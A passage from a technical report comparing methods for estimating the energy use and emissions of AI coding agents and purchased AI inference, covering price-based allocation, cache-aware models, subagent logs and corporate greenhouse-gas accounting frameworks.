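In ISO 14044's terms, Couch's method is allocation by economic value, which the standard treats as a last resort. The shared process is the query, and he divides its 40 watt-hours between reading the input and writing the output according to what Anthropic charges for each. He had little choice because Anthropic's customers can't measure the servers' energy use, but Anthropic could use a better method.

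Price and energy are related because a token that occupies an accelerator for longer costs the provider more and uses more electricity. Couch nevertheless calls his assumption "pretty silly", because prices also reflect business strategy and the true energy ratio isn't constant. As the input gets longer, the energy needed to read it grows faster than the energy needed to write each output token, so the ratio of output to input energy should fall, while Anthropic's price ratio stays at five to one. Couch cites an analysis that puts output energy at about 15 times input energy for contexts of a few thousand tokens, and Alizadeh and colleagues measured about 121 times for small models on a single accelerator.

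Electricity is also a small part of providers' costs. Hadley Wickham, who develops statistical software, calculated in *How much do tokens really cost?* (2026) that running the open model Kimi K3 on a server with eight accelerators costs about $23,000 a month, of which electricity makes up $700, or 3%. With the server busy 75% of the time, a million tokens would cost $0.25 to produce. Six companies charged about $1.13 per million tokens for a mix typical of coding agents.

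Since many companies sell this same model, their prices offer a test of how well price can stand in for energy. Wickham lists 21 of them, whose charges for the typical mix range from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens. The ratios between different kinds of token vary even more:

| Provider of Kimi K3 | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cache read, $ per million tokens | Output ÷ input | Cache read ÷ input |
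|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 3.00 | 15.00 | 0.30 | 5 | 10% |
| Wafer | 0.28 | 9.60 | 0.13 | 34 | 46% |
| AkashML | 1.20 | 14.00 | 1.20 | 12 | 100% |
| InferenceNet | 0.23 | 16.50 | 0.20 | 72 | 87% |

Providers may use different hardware and use it more or less fully, but that can hardly explain why one company charges five times as much for output as for input and another charges 72 times as much. If Couch had used InferenceNet's price ratio to split the 40 watt-hours between input and output, his input factor would have dropped from 390 to about 290 and his output factor would have risen from 1,950 to about 21,000. An estimate based on AkashML's prices would show no energy savings from caching.

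Token prices can change when energy use doesn't. For example, Anthropic's software adds 10% to the estimated cost of tokens under a rule for processing data in the United States. Wickham cites an estimate that a $200 monthly subscription provides tokens worth $2,000 to $10,000 at list prices, so multiplying the subscription fee by Couch's 78 watt-hours per dollar would understate the energy by a factor of 10 to 50. The Sustainable AI Group found that price is also unreliable for comparing the energy use of different models.

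Couch checked his result against Anthropic's total power use, at the suggestion of Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate. A day of 1,300 watt-hours and about $17.50 of tokens comes to roughly 75 watt-hours per dollar. If Anthropic used the same amount of energy per dollar of its annual revenue of about $10 billion, its inference would draw about 85 megawatts on average. Josh You estimated that inference used more than 80 megawatts of Anthropic's data-centre capacity, which exceeded one gigawatt.

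This agreement is weaker than it looks, because 80 megawatts is a minimum. Any estimate between about 70 and 880 watt-hours per dollar would put inference above that minimum and below one gigawatt. The check makes a much lower figure unlikely, but Couch's estimate could be several times too low. He points out that subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than he assumed, which would raise the total.

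### Starting from the server's power

In November 2026, Wickham, in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, estimated energy per token without using a price ratio. He took the same server for Kimi K3 and divided its power by its output:

1. Eight accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each, plus 1.5 for the other components, draw 12.7 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.25, the total is 15.9.
2. Idle accelerators still draw about 30% of their full power, so a server that is busy 75% of the time uses 10% more energy per token. Wickham raises the power to 17.5 kilowatts to account for this, which gives 12,600 kWh a month.
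3. At full load, the server would process 124 billion tokens a month. At 75%, it processes 93 billion.
4. Dividing 12,600 kWh by 93 billion tokens gives about 0.14 kWh, or 140 watt-hours, per million tokens.

The calculation counts the effect of partial load twice. A server that is busy 75% of the time draws less power than a fully loaded one, and the 10% increase per token already accounts for the smaller number of tokens. Counting the effect once gives about 100 watt-hours per million tokens. That is still above the 69 for Couch's median session and the 53 that Hausfather's total implies, but all three are within a factor of two.

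Wickham describes his figure as the marginal impact of another token and leaves out training and manufacturing. But he divides all the server's electricity, including what it draws when idle, among the tokens, so the figure is an attributional average.

Wickham estimates the energy use of closed models from their price. Kimi K3 used an estimated 0.14 kWh per million tokens and cost him $0.69 per million, so he applied 0.20 kWh per dollar to every model. For his $5,871 of coding-agent use over about six months, this gives an estimate of 1,200 kWh. Applying Kimi's energy per token to the roughly 6 billion tokens in his logs gives 840 kWh instead. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which accounted for 43% of his spending but only 24% of his tokens. The price-based total is too high if Anthropic's margin on Fable is larger than the margin on Kimi, and the token-based total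 is too low if Fable uses more energy per token than Kimi.

The number of tokens a server can process also depends on the kind of work. Wickham took his throughput from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* describes a test that replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the server takes most of each request from its cache. Wickham's own use is similar, but the context can still be much longer or shorter than in the test. Epoch AI calculated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with a model similar to Kimi K2.6, depending on the context length. If the chips drew about the same power throughout that range, the energy per output token would vary 40-fold.

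## Ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent

Hausfather's estimate varied fivefold with the energy he assumed for a cache read. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) calculated that energy from how language models work and applied the result to one engineer's Claude Code logs. The logs cover 42 sessions between 9 June and 18 August 2026, on three software products, two research projects and a customer's project. The researchers divided the sessions into 752 tasks, each made up of a request and everything the agent did until the next request. The engineer used seven versions of Anthropic's models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus.

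The main conversations took 3,723 model calls, which processed 0.99 billion tokens:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 940,461,095 | 94.75% |
| Cache writes | 48,302,053 | 4.87% |
| Output | 3,618,355 | 0.36% |
| Other fresh input | 167,541 | 0.02% |

The models read 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote. Besides the repeated log lines that Hausfather had to remove, the researchers found that Claude Code copies the earlier log into a new file when a user resumes a session. Counting these copies would have raised every total by 28%.

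Other Claude Code users have a similar mix of tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they made up 99.3% of the input in one company's logs. The share varies more across agents and models. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test in which agents program the rules of games, cache reads ranged from 52.9% to 97.4% of input. The totals from the ten weeks are less representative than the mix, because the researchers picked the project folders by inspection and left out the small ones.

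### How a task inherits context

The context an agent sends with each call grows until the user starts a new session or the software summarises the old one. In sessions of at least 20 calls, the average cache read rose from 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last, a factor of 5.3. Within tasks of at least ten calls, it rose by a factor of only 1.4.

Suppose a session starts with 30,000 tokens of instructions and each task adds another 30,000. The first task doubles the context, from 30,000 to 60,000 tokens. The tenth starts with 300,000 and ends with 330,000, an increase of 10%. The context grows 11-fold over the ten tasks, but most tasks add little relative to the context they start with.

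At every step of a session's tenth task, the agent also rereads the text of the previous nine, whether or not the task requires it. In the engineer's sessions, a later task typically started with 88,400 tokens left over from earlier ones, on top of the roughly 31,300 that any new session needs. The number of calls, the task's position in the session and the choice of model together explained 89% of the variation in tokens per task, while the type of task explained only 6%. Even requests for an explanation took a median of 182,000 tokens, though the agent answered most of them without opening a file or running a command.

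### An estimate from output tokens alone

Vartziotis and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the energy. The first is an open-source tool that Rincé and Banse (2025) describe in *EcoLogits*. It produces an attributional assessment of each call to a commercial model, including the servers' electricity, cooling and hardware manufacturing but not training, networks, users' devices or disposal. The developers have to guess the size of closed models and the hardware that runs them. The tool calculates the accelerators' energy as follows:

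accelerator energy = output tokens × energy per output token

The energy per output token depends on the model's assumed size and the batch size. Input tokens don't appear in the formula. In the online discussion *Energy Estimation Accuracy with Input Tokens*, a user asked why, and a developer replied that a typical request involves much more writing than reading. The developer acknowledged that the tool doesn't handle cases such as giving a model a whole book and asking for one character's age.

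EcoLogits works well for the requests its developers designed it for. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, checked it against metered energy in 31 runs with four open models. In the median run, metered energy was 0.9 times the estimate. But a coding agent's calls are more like the question about the book. A typical call in the engineer's logs had 153,355 cached tokens and 804 new ones, and the model wrote 389. EcoLogits estimates 9.9 kWh for the ten weeks.

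### The energy of rereading stored context

Caching reduces prefill computation, but the accelerators still reread the stored results for the whole context for each token they generate. Batching doesn't spread the energy of these reads over several users, because each call in a batch has its own context.

The second estimator, which the researchers call cache-aware, includes this rereading. It extends a model from Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, which calculates energy from the number of arithmetic operations and the amount of data the accelerator moves. The term for rereading is:

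energy of rereading = energy per bit × bits stored per token × number of stored tokens read

In symbols:

E = (e × η × s) × b × A, where A = T_out × T_ctx + T_out × (T_out − 1) ÷ 2

T_out is the number of output tokens, and T_ctx is the number of tokens in the context before the language model starts writing. The second part of A counts the output tokens, which join the context as the language model writes them. The stored results for one token take up b bits, and reading one bit from memory takes energy e. The factors η and s correct for inefficiency and were fitted to measurements when the original model was built.

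For the typical call, A is 389 × 154,159 plus a small correction, or about 60 million reads of stored tokens. At the low estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.6's size, each stored token takes up about 2.3 million bits, and reading a bit takes 96 trillionths of a joule after the corrections. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 13,300 joules, or 3.7 watt-hours. Processing the cached text as new input would have added another 9.3 watt-hours.

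Vartziotis and colleagues ran the calculation under three different assumptions, which were that cached context uses no energy, that the model rereads it, and that the model processes it from scratch in every call. The totals include 106 delegated tasks as they appear in the main log. These entries add less than 1% to the token count.

| Estimate | Typical call, Wh | Ten weeks, kWh | Range, kWh |
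|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 0.71 | 9.9 | 7.2–13.5 |
| Cached context free | 0.66 | 36.8 | 18.5–73.4 |
| Cached context reread | 11.5 | 248 | 105–585 |
| All context processed from scratch | 30.1 | 456 | 232–895 |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the size of Anthropic's models. The main figures are the geometric means of the two ends. The worked example uses the low end, so its 3.7 watt-hours are not directly comparable with the 11.5 in the table.

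Rereading the context raises the estimate from 36.8 to 248 kWh, a factor of 6.7. The remaining factor of 3.7 between the cache-aware estimate and EcoLogits comes from other differences, including the energy used to process new input. A typical call has little new input, but the average is about 13,000 tokens.

### Three answers for the same tokens

Couch's per-token factors, which he derived from Anthropic's prices, offer a third estimate. The following calculation is not in either source. It multiplies the main-conversation token counts, in millions, by his factors in watt-hours per million tokens:

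940.5 × 39 + 48.3 × 490 + 3.62 × 1,950 + 0.17 × 390 ≈ 67,470 Wh, or about 67 kWh

Cache reads account for 36.7 kWh of this total, cache writes for 23.7 and output for 7.1. The three estimates for the ten weeks are about 10, 67 and 248 kWh, a 25-fold range from essentially the same token counts. On the average US grid, the emissions are 4 kg of CO2e by EcoLogits and 96 kg by the cache-aware estimate. Moving the work from Poland's grid to Sweden's would cut the cache-aware emissions by a factor of 15, less than the effect of choosing a different estimator.

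Extended to a working year of 220 days, the cache-aware estimate is 1,070 kWh, almost the same as Hausfather's yearly figure. The agreement is a coincidence, because Hausfather's agent processed about four times as many tokens a week.

Couch's factors and the cache-aware model also differ on which calls use the most energy. By Couch's factors, rereading 150,000 cached tokens uses 5.9 watt-hours regardless of the answer's length. In the cache-aware model, at the low estimate for Sonnet 4.6, rereading them uses about 0.4 watt-hours if the answer has 40 tokens and 37 watt-hours if it has 4,000. If the energy of cache reads does grow with the answer's length, as in the cache-aware model, no single per-token factor for cache reads can be accurate for both calls.

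Over the ten weeks, the cache-aware model's energy estimate for cached context is about half what it would be if every call processed that context from scratch. Hausfather tested no percentage above 25%. *WFDB-x* (2026), a software project that used Couch's factors for its own coding agents, points out that Anthropic charges 5% of the input price for cache reads with Claude Opus 5.5. Using 5% would lower the estimate from 67 kWh to 49 kWh.

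### How far to trust the cache-aware estimate

Nobody has checked either EcoLogits or the cache-aware model against metered energy for calls with long cached contexts. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* reports errors of 5% to 27% for four model sizes, but only for uncached calls with 500 input and 500 output tokens. Those measurements come from the same study as the data used to fit the correction factors, so they are a weak test even at that length. The typical context in the engineer's logs is about 300 times as long.

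Rereading accounts for about 90% of the servers' energy in the cache-aware estimate, so its total depends almost entirely on this one term. The researchers varied their assumptions one at a time, starting from the low estimate of model size:

| Assumption changed | Ten weeks, kWh | Multiple of EcoLogits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 14.5 |
| No energy for reading stored context from memory | 10 | 1.4 |
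| Memory reads at the rate of an H100 at full power | 33 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.56 instead of 1.2 | 136 | 19 |
| High estimate of model size | 585 | 43 |
| Larger stored context, as in the original equations | 700 | 97 |

None of these changes brings the total down to the EcoLogits figure, but removing the memory reads comes close.

The last row reflects a weakness in how Vartziotis and colleagues adapted the original model. Its equations assume that the server stores a full-size record for every token, but most newer language models store a much smaller one. The researchers used the smaller record but kept correction factors that were right for the larger one. They call this the largest source of uncertainty in the absolute estimates.

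They also compared their energy per bit with that of an Nvidia H100 accelerator. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts while reading memory at top speed uses 26 trillionths of a joule per bit. The cache-aware model's figure is about the same for Haiku, but 3.7 times as high for Sonnet and 6 times as high for Opus. Part of the excess could represent real additional memory traffic, in which case the energy per bit is much closer to the H100's. The researchers conclude that their figures are probably at or near the high end of the plausible range.

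The model probably also overestimates the amount of arithmetic, because it uses six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training, while inference takes about two. This has little direct effect on the cache-aware total, because arithmetic makes up only about 6% of it. But it raises the estimated energy for processing text from scratch, and so probably exaggerates the model's 46% saving from caching.

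The evidence that rereading takes a substantial amount of energy is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount. Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models on a server with H100s. In all three, the time per output token rose almost linearly with context length. At about 93,000 tokens, reading the context took 68% of each step for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for a smaller model, compared with 1% to 3% at 1,000 tokens. In the two models whose cache worked during the test, caching removed at least 91% of the prefill time but left the time per output token within 2% of the uncached figure. These results support the form of the equation, but the test measured time, not energy, and served one call at a time.

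Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, using a model fitted to energy data from 13 open models on H100s. They calculate that caching removes 93% of the prefill energy of an agent's call but none of the energy for rereading, which accounts for 86% of the remaining energy. The cached call still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate is far higher, at 60 to 77 chatbot prompts for their median call, although their contexts are more than twice as long and their chatbot figures come from other companies' models.

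*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports direct energy measurements for shorter contexts, up to 32,672 tokens, using a 30-billion-parameter model with and without caching. By its fitted equations, a context of that length adds about 75 joules to a cached call, while the part of the uncached energy that grows with the square of the length is about 830 joules. This ratio of roughly one to ten would fit Anthropic's usual cache discount, but it changes with context length, so it can't be applied to calls with 150,000 tokens.

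*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) is compatible with the cache-aware estimate, although it concludes that input energy is effectively negligible. Ruf and Detyniecki metered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on an A100 and found that, with efficient software, an output token used about 750 times as much energy as an input token even at 112,000 tokens of context. But they calculated output energy by subtracting the prefill from the total, so their figure for an output token already includes the energy of rereading the context. Their result therefore doesn't justify using the same energy per output token at every context length.

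### Who should carry the inherited energy?

Vartziotis and colleagues recalculated energy use over the ten weeks as if the engineer had started a new session for every task. They kept the basic instructions and each task's calls and output, but removed the context left over from earlier tasks. Cache reads fell by 76%, and the cache-aware estimate fell by 61%, from 248 to 97 kWh. Cache writes rose because the model has to process the basic instructions again in each new session.

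The saving of about 60% is an upper bound for this model, because a new session also loses information that the next task may need. The agent would have to find and read the relevant files again, and the calculation doesn't include those extra calls. The agent might also repeat a mistake recorded in the old conversation. The saving also depends on the estimator. With Couch's factors, the same change in tokens saves about 27%, because the additional cache writes offset part of the saving. With EcoLogits, it saves nothing.

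If inherited context accounts for up to 61% of the energy, the figure for each task depends heavily on which task that energy is assigned to. Suppose task A uses 100 watt-hours. Task B would use 60 in a new session but uses 150 when it follows A in the same session, because the model rereads A's context.

| Rule | Task A, Wh | Task B, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| B carries the inherited energy | 100 | 150 |
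| A carries the inherited energy | 190 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 145 | 105 |

The usual practice is to add up the energy of the calls made during each task, which assigns the inherited energy to B. This is sensible for a programmer deciding whether to start a new session, since the energy is used only if B continues the old one. It is also the only rule that lets the programmer calculate A's figure when A ends. If A's figure included the inherited energy, it would keep rising with every later task in the session. The training share of an answer has a similar problem, because it depends on how many more answers the model will give.

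But assigning it all to B gives identical tasks different energy figures depending on when the programmer did them. A team comparing bug fixes with new features could find a difference that only reflects which kind of work it usually does later in the day. The Shapley value splits the 90 watt-hours equally, since the rereading needs both A's text and B's output. With dozens of tasks in a session, though, the analyst would need to know which task each stored token came from.

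If the tasks belong to one piece of work, the simplest solution is to use the whole session as the functional unit and report 250 watt-hours for both together. This avoids allocation, as ISO 14044 recommends. It doesn't help when a session mixes work for two customers, which is another reason to start a new session between unrelated tasks.

### Work the main log leaves out

A Claude Code agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second assistant with its own context. When the subagent finishes, the main log records only the tokens from its last model call. In one case, a subagent made eight calls that read 284,186 cached tokens in total, but the main log recorded only the 54,079 read in the eighth call.

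Claude Code keeps subagents' logs in separate files. Vartziotis and colleagues found these files for all 106 completed delegations in which the main agent waited for the result. The subagents made 1,334 calls and processed 59.8 million tokens, ten times the 6.0 million recorded in the main log.

Correcting the count raised the estimated energy of these delegations by a factor of only 1.6, from 4.8 to 7.8 kWh, for two reasons. First, the main log had already captured the last call of each run, which usually has the longest context and so uses the most energy. Second, the main log often didn't record the subagent's model, and the researchers had assumed it was the same as the main agent's, usually Sonnet or Opus. Most of the calls had actually gone to Haiku, which by their estimate uses about a tenth of the energy of Opus.

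Another 2.0 kWh came from eight subagents that had worked in the background, while nine more left too little data for an estimate. Together, the corrections raised the low estimate for the ten weeks from 105 to 110 kWh, or about 5%. The increase is small because the engineer delegated little work to subagents, which accounted for about 6% of the tokens and 9% of the energy even after correction.

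The error could be much larger for users who delegate more. The *WFDB-x* team made 18,655 model calls over 15 days, across one main session and 166 subagent sessions. A count based only on the main session's log could miss most of such a project's tokens. If the subagents ran on the same large model as the main agent, a switch to Haiku would not offset the missing energy.

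## Counting purchased AI in a company's greenhouse-gas inventory

The estimates so far cover a call, a session or one person's work. A company reporting its emissions has to count a year of AI use by all its staff and decide where that use belongs in its greenhouse-gas inventory. The reported emissions depend on energy factors per token and on accounting rules that the GHG Protocol is now rewriting.

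### One kilowatt-hour in three inventories

Suppose a coding assistant uses one kilowatt-hour on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kWh. A cloud company owns the data centre and the servers, an AI developer rents computing from it, and a software firm pays the developer to use the assistant. The cloud company bought the electricity, so it reports the 400 grams in scope 2. The developer bought computing and the software firm bought an AI service, so both report the emissions in scope 3, under purchased goods and services (category 1).

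Other arrangements move the same emissions to a different scope:

| Arrangement | Owner of the data centre | AI developer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents computing | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Developer leases the whole site and runs it | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Developer owns the site | – | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Owner burns gas on site, developer rents computing | Scope 1 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |

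If the software firm instead runs an open model on its own servers, the electricity is in its own scope 2.

The second row assumes that the companies draw up their inventories by operational control. Under this rule, a company counts the sites whose operating policies it has the authority to set, which can include sites it rents. The GHG Protocol also allows companies to use financial control. Under that rule, a tenant counts a site it holds under a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, but not a site it holds under an ordinary operating lease.

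When a landlord and a tenant use different control rules, the site's electricity can be missing from both companies' scope 2. A landlord that uses operational control can say that the tenant runs the site, while a tenant that uses financial control can say that the landlord owns it. Both then report the electricity in scope 3.

In *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) points out that a customer buying tokens neither has the accelerators on its balance sheet nor leases them, so the categories for capital goods and leased assets don't apply. A customer that reserves accelerators by the hour counts every hour in the contract, including the hours it doesn't use, and so is responsible for that idle capacity.

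Adding up the three inventories in the first row gives 1,200 grams, although the power station emitted only 400. The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap because the cloud company can improve its cooling, the developer can run larger batches, and the software firm can choose a smaller model. A total for an industry or a country should include only scope 1 emissions, which each belong to one company.

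Counting the same emissions twice within one inventory is an error. Many firms estimate emissions from purchased services by multiplying their spending by an average emission factor. A firm that switches to a token-based estimate for its coding agents has to remove those invoices from the spending calculation.

The software firm should count more than 400 grams for the kilowatt-hour. Category 1 covers all emissions up to the point where the customer receives the service, and Llopis-Garcia concludes that this includes extracting the fuel, making the servers and constructing the data centre. The GHG Protocol's Product Standard, by contrast, lets companies leave out capital goods such as servers.

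### Watershed's framework

Watershed sells carbon-management software, and its clients include Walmart and Dollar Tree, according to Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions*. In mid-2026, Watershed published the framework whose energy factors Hausfather used for his Claude Code sessions. Six of the eight people who wrote *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* work for the company.

The boundary includes accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, data-centre overhead, hardware manufacturing and training. It excludes users' devices, whose electricity the customer already counts in scope 2. The unit is kilograms of CO2e per million tokens. Companies also report their electricity use, so they can tell whether their emissions fell because they used less energy or because the grid became cleaner.

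Watershed chose tokens because providers bill by them and many companies already track them. It acknowledges that token counts are a poor measure of the quality of the work, so a wordy model could look better than it should. It thinks emissions per completed task might be a better unit, but auditors have no way to check the quality of what a model produces.

A company uses the most detailed of three tiers for which it has data:

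- **Spend Tier:** multiply spending by 0.134 kg of CO2e per US dollar. The factor is an average for the American data-processing and hosting industry in 2023.
- **Activity Tier:** multiply input and output tokens by separate energy factors, then by the PUE and the carbon intensity of the grid. Add 0.017 kg per million tokens for hardware and, on a separate line, 0.1 kg for training.
- **Provider Tier:** use emissions per token from the provider.

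The Activity Tier's energy factors, 320 watt-hours per million input tokens and 960 per million output tokens, come from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt. Watershed assumed a length of about 500 tokens and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. A prompt with 375 input and 125 output tokens reproduces the 0.24. The framework then multiplies by a PUE of 1.10, but Llopis-Garcia notes that this counts facility overhead twice, because Google's figure already includes it.

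Watershed illustrates the tiers with a hypothetical financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a language model and uses 17.6 billion tokens. The Spend Tier gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, while a detailed Activity Tier calculation gives 5.4 tonnes, including 1.8 from training. Watershed attributes the gap to the high price of leading models, since a dollar spent on them buys less electricity than a dollar spent on ordinary web hosting. It warns that the Spend Tier can also underestimate emissions.

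The Provider Tier is still mostly theoretical. In the example, Watershed had to use Google's figure for a median prompt as a stand-in, although that figure isn't specific to any customer, model or region.

### Llopis-Garcia's four tiers

Llopis-Garcia is a founder of SOMA AI, which sells sustainability-reporting software that uses his method, and he says in the paper that Watershed is a competitor. The first version appeared in June 2026. A later revision, based on the third version of his dataset and sources consulted as late as October, has four tiers:

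| Tier | Data the customer has | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending | Adjust for inflation and multiply by an industry average |
| 2a | Tokens by model | Weight the tokens and multiply by a factor for the model and region |
| 2b | Messages or number of users | Estimate the tokens, then continue as in 2a |
| 3 | A carbon report from the provider | Use the provider's figure |

Tier 2b, the main addition to Watershed's scheme, covers products that report messages or users but not tokens. For ordinary chat, the default is 928 input and 282 output tokens per message. If the message count is also missing, the default is 30 messages per active user per month. A company using a coding agent has to count model calls instead of the messages people type. Tier 3 is empty for now because no major provider gives customers independently checked emissions figures for the models they use.

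The same product can fall into different tiers depending on the contract. Customers on Anthropic's usage-based business plan can download token counts by user and model, so tier 2a applies. Customers on the per-user plan see only usage credits and have to use tier 2b.

For tier 2a, Llopis-Garcia converts all tokens to "effective tokens", based on the energy of an output token:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × fresh input + 0.05 × cache reads) ÷ 1.339

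The energy data come from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark that divides the accelerator energy of a whole request by its output tokens. That figure already includes the energy used to read the input, so the method divides it by 1.339 to avoid counting that energy twice. In the method, a typical coding-agent call has 7,614 fresh input tokens, 76,986 cache-read tokens and 400 output tokens. These 85,000 tokens come to about 4,900 effective tokens.

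The method assigns each closed model to a small, mid or frontier class, usually by its place in the developer's price list. Anthropic's Haiku is small, Sonnet mid and Opus frontier. The method then gives each class the average energy use of the open models in it. The typical call uses 1.15 watt-hours with a mid-class model and 4.28 with a frontier one. If a firm can't tell which model it used, it has to assume the frontier class.

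The results are probably too low, at least for the mid class. Llopis-Garcia uses the most efficient server configuration that still gives each user at least 20 tokens a second. Averaging all the configurations that are fast enough would multiply the mid-class factor by 2.8. Published estimates for chat queries to comparable models are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high as his. Nobody has tested the method against metered energy from a commercial service, and no published measurement supports the weight of 0.05 for cache reads.

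### One coding bill, by spending and by tokens

According to Anthropic's documentation, companies using Claude Code spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month. At the midpoint, a firm with 50 developers would spend $120,000 a year. Llopis-Garcia calculates from Anthropic's list prices and an example session in the documentation that this sum would buy about 216 billion tokens. These developers are probably heavy users, since figures from OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, imply at most a seventeenth as many tokens per developer.

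A spending-based estimate multiplies the amount spent by an emission factor. For $120,000 of spending, Watershed's factor of 0.134 kg per dollar gives 16.1 tonnes. Llopis-Garcia's tier 1 uses an Austrian average for computer services, 0.1181 kg per euro at 2019 prices, which gives 10.2 tonnes after converting at $1.13 to the euro and adjusting for inflation.

The token estimates below apply both methods to about 2.5 million typical calls. All use Watershed's default grid factor of 341 grams per kWh, so differences between grids don't affect the results.

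| Method | Electricity, kWh | Without training, tonnes CO2e | With training, tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watershed, all input at the full rate | 76,900 | 29.9 | 51.5 |
| Watershed, cache reads at 10% | 14,800 | 8.7 | 30.4 |
| Llopis-Garcia, mid class | 2,900 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | 10,900 | 3.9 | 6.7 |

The totals with training range from 1.7 to 51.5 tonnes, a factor of 30, for the same number of tokens. The frontier row assumes the firm buys tokens at mid-class prices. At frontier prices, $120,000 buys about 60% as many, which lowers the total to 4.0 tonnes.

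With Watershed's factors, the spending-based estimate was too high for the financial company, but for the software firm it is less than a third of the default token-based estimate. The financial company paid $5.68 per million tokens, while the software firm pays $0.55 because most of its tokens are cheap cache reads. A factor per dollar therefore assigns about ten times as much CO2e to each of the financial company's tokens as to each of the software firm's.

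Watershed's default has no separate rate for cache reads, a serious weakness for coding agents. The framework allows a lower rate if the provider reports cache reads, as Anthropic does. The second row counts them at 10% of the fresh-input rate, the share Hausfather assumed, which reduces the calculated electricity by four-fifths.

Most of the remaining difference between the two methods comes from training emissions. Watershed divides 10,000 tonnes by an assumed 100 trillion tokens over a model's life. Llopis-Garcia divides Meta's published emissions for training two of its Llama models (2,040 tonnes for the mid class and 8,930 for the frontier class) by 695 trillion tokens. He extrapolated the token count from OpenAI's statement that one coding model served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. Both methods assign the same training emissions to a token the model rereads as to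 one it writes, so coding agents, which reread a lot of text, get a large share.

The electricity figures can be compared with the estimates from users' logs:

| Estimate | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits, one engineer's ten weeks | 10 |
| Llopis-Garcia, mid class | 14 |
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | 50 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 53 |
| Watershed, cache reads at 10% | 68 |
| Couch, median session | 69 |
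| Cache-aware model, one engineer's ten weeks | 250 |
| Watershed, all input at the full rate | 355 |

The agreement among the low estimates is weak evidence, because EcoLogits and Llopis-Garcia both take their energy data from ML.ENERGY. Hausfather and Couch both used the 10% ratio, which is also assumed in the lower Watershed figure. The software firm could defend an electricity figure from about 3,000 to more than 50,000 kWh a year. It would do best to report the token count and method with the result, so that it can recalculate when a provider publishes better data.

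Emissions from AI use in office work are tiny. Llopis-Garcia calculates 8.5 kg of CO2e a year for a hypothetical 200-person consultancy that uses a chatbot and a modest amount of direct model access. The same method gives 2.1 tonnes for the 50 developers using a mid-class model, about 250 times as much. Both examples assume a world-average electricity grid.

### Which grid figure to use

All these estimates multiply the kilowatt-hours by a grid emissions factor, and companies disagree about which factor is right. The following example compares the options for a data centre that draws a steady 100 kilowatts, or 2,400 kWh a day. The grid emits an average of 400 grams per kWh, and the residual mix of unclaimed power emits 500. The operator buys certificates for 2,400 kWh of solar power, which the panels produce at 300 kWh an hour for eight hours.

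| Method | Calculation | kg CO2e per day |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 2,400 kWh × 400 g | 960 |
| Market-based, yearly matching | Certificates cover all 2,400 kWh | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | Certificates cover 800 kWh; 1,600 kWh × 500 g | 800 |
| Long-run marginal, new demand met by gas | 2,400 kWh × 400 g | 960 |
| Long-run marginal, new demand met by wind | 2,400 kWh × about 0 g | About 0 |

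Under the current rules, companies usually match certificates to their consumption over a year, so surplus solar power at noon can offset coal power at midnight. In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching for scope 2, under which a certificate counts only if the power station produced the electricity in the hour the data centre used it. Supporters argue that this brings the accounts closer to how a grid works and rewards storage and round-the-clock clean power. Opponents argue that it makes contracts more expensive and could discourage companies from buying clean power at all.

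The long-run marginal rate accounts for the power stations that companies build, or don't build, because demand has changed permanently. Watershed thinks it may suit large and growing loads such as AI data centres better than an average rate. However, nobody can observe what would have been built otherwise, and experts dispute the methods for estimating it, so Watershed makes the rate optional.

Under the current standards, the market-based method applies to scope 2 but not to scope 3, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). The operator in the example can therefore report zero, but a software firm that buys its services has no agreed way to use that figure in its own inventory. Watershed recommends that customers report both market-based and location-based figures anyway, since a location-based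 figure alone gives them no reason to prefer a provider that buys clean power. It also wants providers to spread clean power evenly over their services. Otherwise, a provider could assign all its certificates to its AI products and bring their reported emissions close to zero without buying any more clean electricity.

Llopis-Garcia uses only location-based averages. A provider's contracts can lower a customer's figure only through a tier 3 report, which no major provider offers.

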